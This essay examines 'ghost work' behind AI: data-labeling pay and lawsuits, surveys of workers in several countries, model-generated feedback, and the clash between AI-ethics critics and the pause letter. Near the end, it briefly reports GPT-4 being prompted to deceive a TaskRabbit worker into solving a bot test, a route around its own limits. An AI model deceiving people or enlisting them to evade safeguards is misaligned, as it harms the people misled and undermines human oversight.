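Workers have argued in several lawsuits that the companies should have treated them as employees. Steve McKinney, who did tasks for Outlier, sued Scale AI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce or deny their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court has given preliminary approval,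 according to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The settlement does not decide whether the workers were legally employees. The federal Department of Labor had also been investigating Scale but dropped the case in May 2025, on the same day that another worker sued, Gazetteer SF reported.

Mercor faces a similar case, filed on behalf of more than 30,000 people (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). A month later, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, a private process outside the courts (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

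Katya and a lawyer who earns $400 an hour on free evenings might well do similar tasks, but Katya's work is much closer to what Gray and Suri meant by ghost work. The lawyer can walk away from a bad project, and it would be odd to call such work devalued. After losing the first project, Katya took another on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes between the contract and the first briefing, and worked until she had to sleep. The difference is mostly whether they have something to fall back on, which fits Gray and Suri's definition. Secrecy and contractor status alone don't make a job ghost work, since most management consultants have signed a secrecy agreement at some point.

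### Lower-paid workers elsewhere

Specialists have not replaced the poorly paid workforce abroad. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela. One family there began labeling road scenes and supermarket products during the pandemic, after the 13-year-old son opened an account on a platform called Hive. Their best day was in December 2020, when they earned $20. By the summer of 2021, they were earning less than $5 a week on Hive, too little to cash out. The pay fell sharply while tasks were still available, so competition from other workers may explain more of the decline than automation.

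*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) draws on 639 complete responses to a questionnaire posted as a task on two platforms in 2024. Respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour, a little above the national average of $1.01. Their platform income was about $59 a month, less than half the minimum wage, mainly because they averaged only 12 hours a week. Three-quarters said they needed the money to pay their bills. Most had used UHRS, the Microsoft system that Gray and Suri studied a decade earlier.

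For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months with platform workers in Bangladesh and interviewed 34, of whom 15 did data annotation. Many saw platform work as a prestigious tech job. They also described secrecy agreements, clients who barred them from showing finished work in a portfolio, and threats of legal action if they claimed credit for it. Some posed as Americans to get better jobs. The researchers recruited partly through training centers, which people who think badly of the work are unlikely to attend, but Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues also found pride in the work in a sample of 100 workers in 16 countries, reported in *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*.

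| Workers | Reported pay per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys (PYMNTS) | $400 | Advertised |
| Outlier experts (Dawn) | $30 to $50 | Advertised |
| GlobalLogic raters in the US (Futurism) | $16 to $21 | Press report |
| US data workers (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) | $15 | Median in a self-selected survey |
| Egyptian data workers (Raymond and colleagues) | $1.22 | Average in a survey on two platforms |

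Posada argues that gig-style terms have spread even to doctors and lawyers, according to Hendrix's summary in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026). Pay, however, has not converged. Scale AI owns both Outlier and Remotasks, and Dawn reports that Remotasks pays about one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale says that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates, which contradicts Dawn's report if both refer to the same tasks.

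### Testing the last-mile prediction

Gray and Suri predicted that automating one task would keep creating temporary human work on harder ones, and so far it has. Companies were paying people to label couches when the book appeared, to rank a chatbot's answers by 2022, and to write medical rubrics by 2025. AI took over much of Katya's old field, then created a short-lived job for her teaching a model to do similar work. The super raters' jobs opened in 2023, and many had closed two years later.

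The main evidence against the prediction is that models now do a good part of the rating themselves. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known origin of the practice. It has two stages:

1. A chatbot answers a harmful request, criticizes its own answer in light of a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers.
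2. The retrained model produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the one that better follows a principle. These choices take the place of human ones in training the reward model.

Models supplied about 183,000 comparisons on harmlessness this way, while people still supplied about 135,000 on helpfulness. The method removed people from the part of the job most likely to involve disturbing text. A year later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and model feedback in *RLAIF* (2023). They trained one summarizing model on human preferences and another on a model's preferences, and human judges liked the two models' summaries about equally.

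Developers now combine these methods. Programs check code and mathematics, while models generate practice problems and grade answers against rubrics that experts wrote. Even ratings attributed to people can be partly machine-generated. Lauzon said that GlobalLogic told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, instead of spending an hour on research. A Digitive worker had rated AI answers to tasks that were themselves about rating AI.

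AI can also now do things that the book assumed it couldn't. A current chatbot can recognize a camelback couch, caption a video and judge whether a post is hateful, without anyone labeling examples for that task. People kept finding work because developers wanted something even harder. But in its recommendation of Dzieza's feature, Longreads warns that people will eventually run out of skills to sell.

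Gray and Suri's prediction has held up better than one might have expected in 2022, but in a way that helps fewer people. The Venezuelan family could not move on to writing rubrics for lawyers. Developers can also reuse what people produce. Once a physician has written the criteria, a model can apply them to any number of replies, much as InstructGPT's reward model scored new answers after people had ranked a sample. The total amount of human work may therefore shrink even if every stage still needs some.

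Spending figures alone can't show whether the amount of work is shrinking. Dawn cites a consultancy's estimate that data labeling was a $3.8 billion market in 2024 and would exceed $17 billion within five years, about 4.5 times as much. If the average cost of an hour rose tenfold over the same period, from $15 to $150, the number of hours would fall by more than half. Headcounts don't measure hours either, because Mercor's 30,000 people a week could include some who worked for only an afternoon.

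The most useful figure would be the total hours people work on AI data each year, by skill level. If hours fell for simple labeling but rose by at least as much for expert work, that would support Gray and Suri. If hours fell at every level for several years while developers kept releasing better models, the work that AI still leaves to people would be shrinking. Nobody has published such a count, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity found so little public data that they could only estimate the size of the workforce, at "likely tens of thousands".

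## How critics use ghost work against the AI labs' priorities

Critics of the AI industry cite ghost workers, though there is no reliable count of them, to argue that labs and researchers who warn about human extinction are worrying about the wrong thing. The best-known clash was over *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. FLI called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, whose foundation had been FLI's largest listed donor in 2021.

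FLI did ask in its letter whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", as reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). That question concerns people who may lose their jobs to AI, not the workers who make it.

The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), the paper's four listed authors, replied on March 31 through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. They accused FLI of ignoring existing harms, starting with "worker exploitation and massive data theft", as quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including workers who develop post-traumatic stress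 from filtering the output of generative systems. TIME had published its report on Sama's work for OpenAI ten weeks earlier.

Their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was a little unfair. They listed synthetic media among those harms and agreed with FLI's proposal for watermarks to help identify it, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. Their complaint about labor is more justified.

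### Who uses the term

Five months before the reply, Gebru used the term "ghost work" in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2022 essay for the magazine Noema written with Adrienne Williams and Milagros Miceli. The reply itself does not use the term. The essay credits it to Gray and Suri and defines it as "the downplayed human labor driving 'AI'". Williams is a former Amazon delivery driver, and Miceli has studied data annotators in Syria, Bulgaria and Argentina. Their essay covers delivery drivers and warehouse workers as well as people who label data. Customers can see Amazon drivers, so at times the essay's argument is about low-paid work in the technology industry generally.

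The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). Bender described work "hidden behind the facade of artificial intelligence" in *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview about the book (Hendrix, 2025). The journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires in *Empire of AI* (2025), partly because of how they obtain labor. In an earlier article on Gray and Suri's book, Hao wrote that workers train algorithms "until they've automated their own jobs away". Gray and Suri did predict this, but they also expected new temporary work to follow.

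These writers claim that known harms should come before speculative ones, that talk of extinction is a distraction, and that calling AI an autonomous agent hides the people behind it. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

### Should known harms come first?

Nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but people in Nairobi have already read the graphic passages. The companies involved know what would help and can afford it. On this view, companies owe decent pay and counseling to the people whose work they use, and a lab can't put these off even if it has something bigger to think about. Margaret Mitchell, who worked on both the 2021 paper and the reply to FLI, made the moral point in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

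The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered critics in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which lists "adverse impact on labor" among present harms and says that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive challenges". That is correct, but easy to say. FLI named several initiatives it had supported, such as the EU AI Act and a US government framework for managing AI risks, but none was mainly about the pay or treatment of data workers.

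A better reply is that the certainty of a harm doesn't settle whether it should come first. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as extinction at 5 percent. This figure is an opinion, not a measurement, but ignoring the risk would require being very confident that the true probability is tiny.

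The critics are that confident, or close to it. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* quotes Gebru and colleagues, who call the risks hypothetical and blame concern about them on "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the far future is a key moral priority. But people who aren't longtermists can also worry about extinction, because it would kill everyone now alive, including data workers. The real disagreement is over how likely a catastrophe is, and evidence about wages in Nairobi doesn't help settle that.

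The ranking also matters less for ghost work than either side implies. A raise for Sama's labelers would have cost OpenAI so little that any lab could pay for one without canceling safety research. The case for paying these workers properly therefore doesn't depend on whether extinction is a serious risk.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Williams, Miceli and Gebru write that talk of sentient machines "only distracts us" from holding corporations accountable. Bender and Hanna argued in Scientific American in 2023 that AI labs' warnings about existential risk misdirect regulators. The argument is most plausible for scarce resources, such as a legislature's time or a foundation's grant money. Labs also have a motive to emphasize future risks, because a rule about machines that don't exist yet places no burden on them today.

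Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens to public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total:

- 3,000 Americans in February
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May
- 4,800 Americans in June

The researchers assigned people to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

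People who read headlines about existential risk became more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The table shows the headlines' effect on their ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |
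| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few would probably look significant by chance. The only sign of distraction, the drop of 0.42 points in May, just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction, and the larger June study did not reproduce it. There is no consistent evidence that reading about extinction makes people care less about immediate harms.

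This study is a good test of a narrower claim than the one the critics care most about. Respondents can rate every risk ten out of ten, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and must choose which bills to hear. Participants also read the headlines once, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are mainly bias, misinformation and job losses, and a person could stay just as worried about misinformation without ever hearing about the data workers at Sama.

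The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, answers the critics in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. He calls the result "rather definitive" and says that existential headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms. The data don't support the second claim well, because the increase in February had mostly faded by June. Mowshowitz also quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, who said he had been wrong about distraction, both for individual opinions and for the coalitions that influence policy. Narayanan gave the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and said that the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other since then, despite being unwilling to work together.

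Other evidence counts against the distraction claim. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilized them least, in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential. Extinction seems to compete poorly for the public's attention. The privacy group EPIC (2024) accuses the industry of trying to steer discussion toward hypothetical future risks, but it reported that the focus was "now squarely on the present". Advocates like to report progress, so EPIC's statement deserves less weight than Narayanan's admission.

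Governments have spent time on the risk of human extinction from AI. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial against "AI doomsday" talk, notes that the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But this distracted officials from data workers only if they would otherwise have spent the time on them. It seems unlikely that British ministers would have used it to discuss Kenyan labor law. To judge whether the labs were distracted, we would need to know what they spend on checking conditions at their suppliers.

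Some policies do conflict. Mowshowitz concedes that a limited pool of money forces a choice. A commenter on *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI* points out that many people worried about extinction have wanted fewer companies in the race, which concentrates power. Fewer labs would also mean fewer clients for outsourcing firms, and Sama's layoffs after Meta left show how badly losing a client can hurt workers.

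A long pause in AI development could also hurt data workers. One commenter on Mowshowitz's essay argues that a halt would ease many short-term harms as well. That may be true of misinformation, but people who label data would lose income, and the Kenyan workers objected when Sama ended the OpenAI contract. FLI's six-month proposal covered only the largest models, so it would probably have had little effect on these workers. Anyone who wants a permanent halt should say what would happen to them.

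Some researchers want the AI safety field to take on labor issues. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that the field should prioritize the future of work, calls for support for displaced workers and royalties for people whose creations train AI. But the six risks it lists are about automation, access to AI, learning and creative work, and none is about the people who label data.

### The people behind "the AI"

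The critics' third objection is to the language used to describe AI. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects even to the term "artificial intelligence", which she says does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. Gebru and colleagues argue that describing software as an agent misplaces responsibility, because only the people who build a system can answer for what it does. Saying that ChatGPT refused a harmful request leaves out the worker who labeled the examples, the outsourcing firm and OpenAI. OpenAI already said that Sama was responsible for pay and counseling, and treating the software as another responsible party makes it even harder to work out whom to blame.

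Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, likewise argue that the story of autonomous AI obscures a network of "ghost workers". Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, describe a more literal deception, in which workers in Madagascar watched security footage day and night for cameras sold as AI-powered. They also cite a finding that 40 percent of 2,830 European AI startups showed no evidence of using AI, and take it as a sign of how often companies hide human labor. That doesn't follow, because a startup without AI may be running ordinary software.

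Gray's own complaint is narrower. She objects that companies sell contract labor as automation, which hides the workers from customers and makes it easier to treat them badly. Someone at FLI could agree with all of this, because it doesn't imply that the technology is weak or that people who fear it are mistaken.

Williams, Miceli and Gebru go further and call superintelligent machines "far from reality". That was more reasonable in October 2022, when they wrote it, than it is now that models do much of the captioning, moderation and rating that people used to do. Hidden labor is also poor evidence about danger. A nuclear weapon is no safer because badly paid miners dug the uranium. The risk doesn't depend on sentience, which the essay also dismisses, because a system could do enormous damage without feeling anything.

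On-demand labor could even make AI more dangerous. In its answers to critics, FLI mentions a case that OpenAI documented, in which people prompted GPT-4 to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep out bots. A model that can hire people through an API can get past some of its own limits, and the worker may not know who the client is. So humans do not necessarily control a system that depends on their labor.

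The language argument is also weaker against the pause letter than against corporate marketing. FLI warned of "nonhuman minds" but still held their makers responsible. It addressed its demand to AI labs and said that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a line that Gebru and colleagues quoted with approval.

### Visibility and power

Williams and Miceli, who use the term "ghost work" themselves, doubt that it would be enough for every ChatGPT user to know about the workers in Nairobi. They want enforceable labor standards and a way for workers to take part in decisions. A co-writer of the documentary *In the Belly of AI*, whom Democracy Now! quoted in August 2026, is more hopeful about recognition but still calls it only "the first step".

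The record so far supports them. Bad press probably helped end Sama's OpenAI project, and the labelers lost a bonus or a job when it ended. Google's search raters, by contrast, got a raise after a union campaign. These are only two cases, and the union had the advantage of operating in the United States. But the raters asked for something specific, while the publicity about Sama mainly gave the companies a reason to leave.

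Labor process theory, which goes back to Karl Marx, offers a deeper reason to expect little from exposing ghost work. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) explains the theory for researchers who design workplace software. An employer buys a person's capacity to work for a certain period and tries to get as much work out of it as possible. If a labeler covers her wage in the first three hours of a nine-hour shift, the other six hours produce surplus value, which goes to the employer. In this theory, workers are exploited because they have to produce that surplus to make a living, even if the pay and conditions are decent. It holds that the wage contract hides this exploitation by looking like a fair exchange, so learning who the labelers are would not change it.

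The theory helps show why better publicity and better bargaining power are different things, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to ghost work. By its definition, workers at almost any profitable company are exploited, so we can't use it to identify what was especially wrong at Sama. It can also explain why exploited workers might be content. The sociologist Michael Burawoy found that machinists enjoyed trying to beat their quotas, and he saw this as a way of winning their consent to exploitation. He may well have been right about his machine shop. But if complaints are evidence of exploitation and satisfaction is evidence of consent to it, no survey of data workers could count against the theory.

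Williams, Miceli and Gebru put their hopes in workers organizing across borders and pay grades. They say that companies are reluctant to lose highly paid engineers, who can therefore take more risks than contractors. Their own example shows the limits of that protection. Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, designers at Amazon's headquarters, helped organize a climate campaign, and more than 8,700 employees signed its open letter. Amazon fired both women hours after a colleague invited office staff to hear warehouse workers describe their conditions. The National Labor Relations Board found the firings illegal, and Amazon later settled.

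The essay also predicts that companies forbidden to exploit workers could not spread harmful technology as quickly. If so, organizing workers would achieve some of what FLI wanted from a pause. Higher wages alone probably wouldn't slow the companies down, since the Sama contracts cost OpenAI so little and labs now pay some specialists hundreds of dollars an hour. A coordinated refusal to do certain work might, but it would have to include people who are hard to replace with other workers or a model.

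Miceli also leads the Data Workers' Inquiry, a 2024 project in which data workers in several countries investigate their own workplaces. It takes its name from a questionnaire Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. The workers choose their own questions and present the results in formats such as reports, podcasts and films. They know things an outside researcher might never think to ask about, and colleagues may trust them more. But like the union's survey of American raters, the project can't show how common a problem is.

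Bender told Hendrix that such projects are "hugely meaningful" even when small, and that laws protecting the right to organize are an important kind of AI regulation. Hanna was more cautious. She mentioned the Data Labelers Association and the African Content Moderators Union, but said that not many people had joined such groups so far and organizing across borders is very hard when working conditions differ so much between countries.
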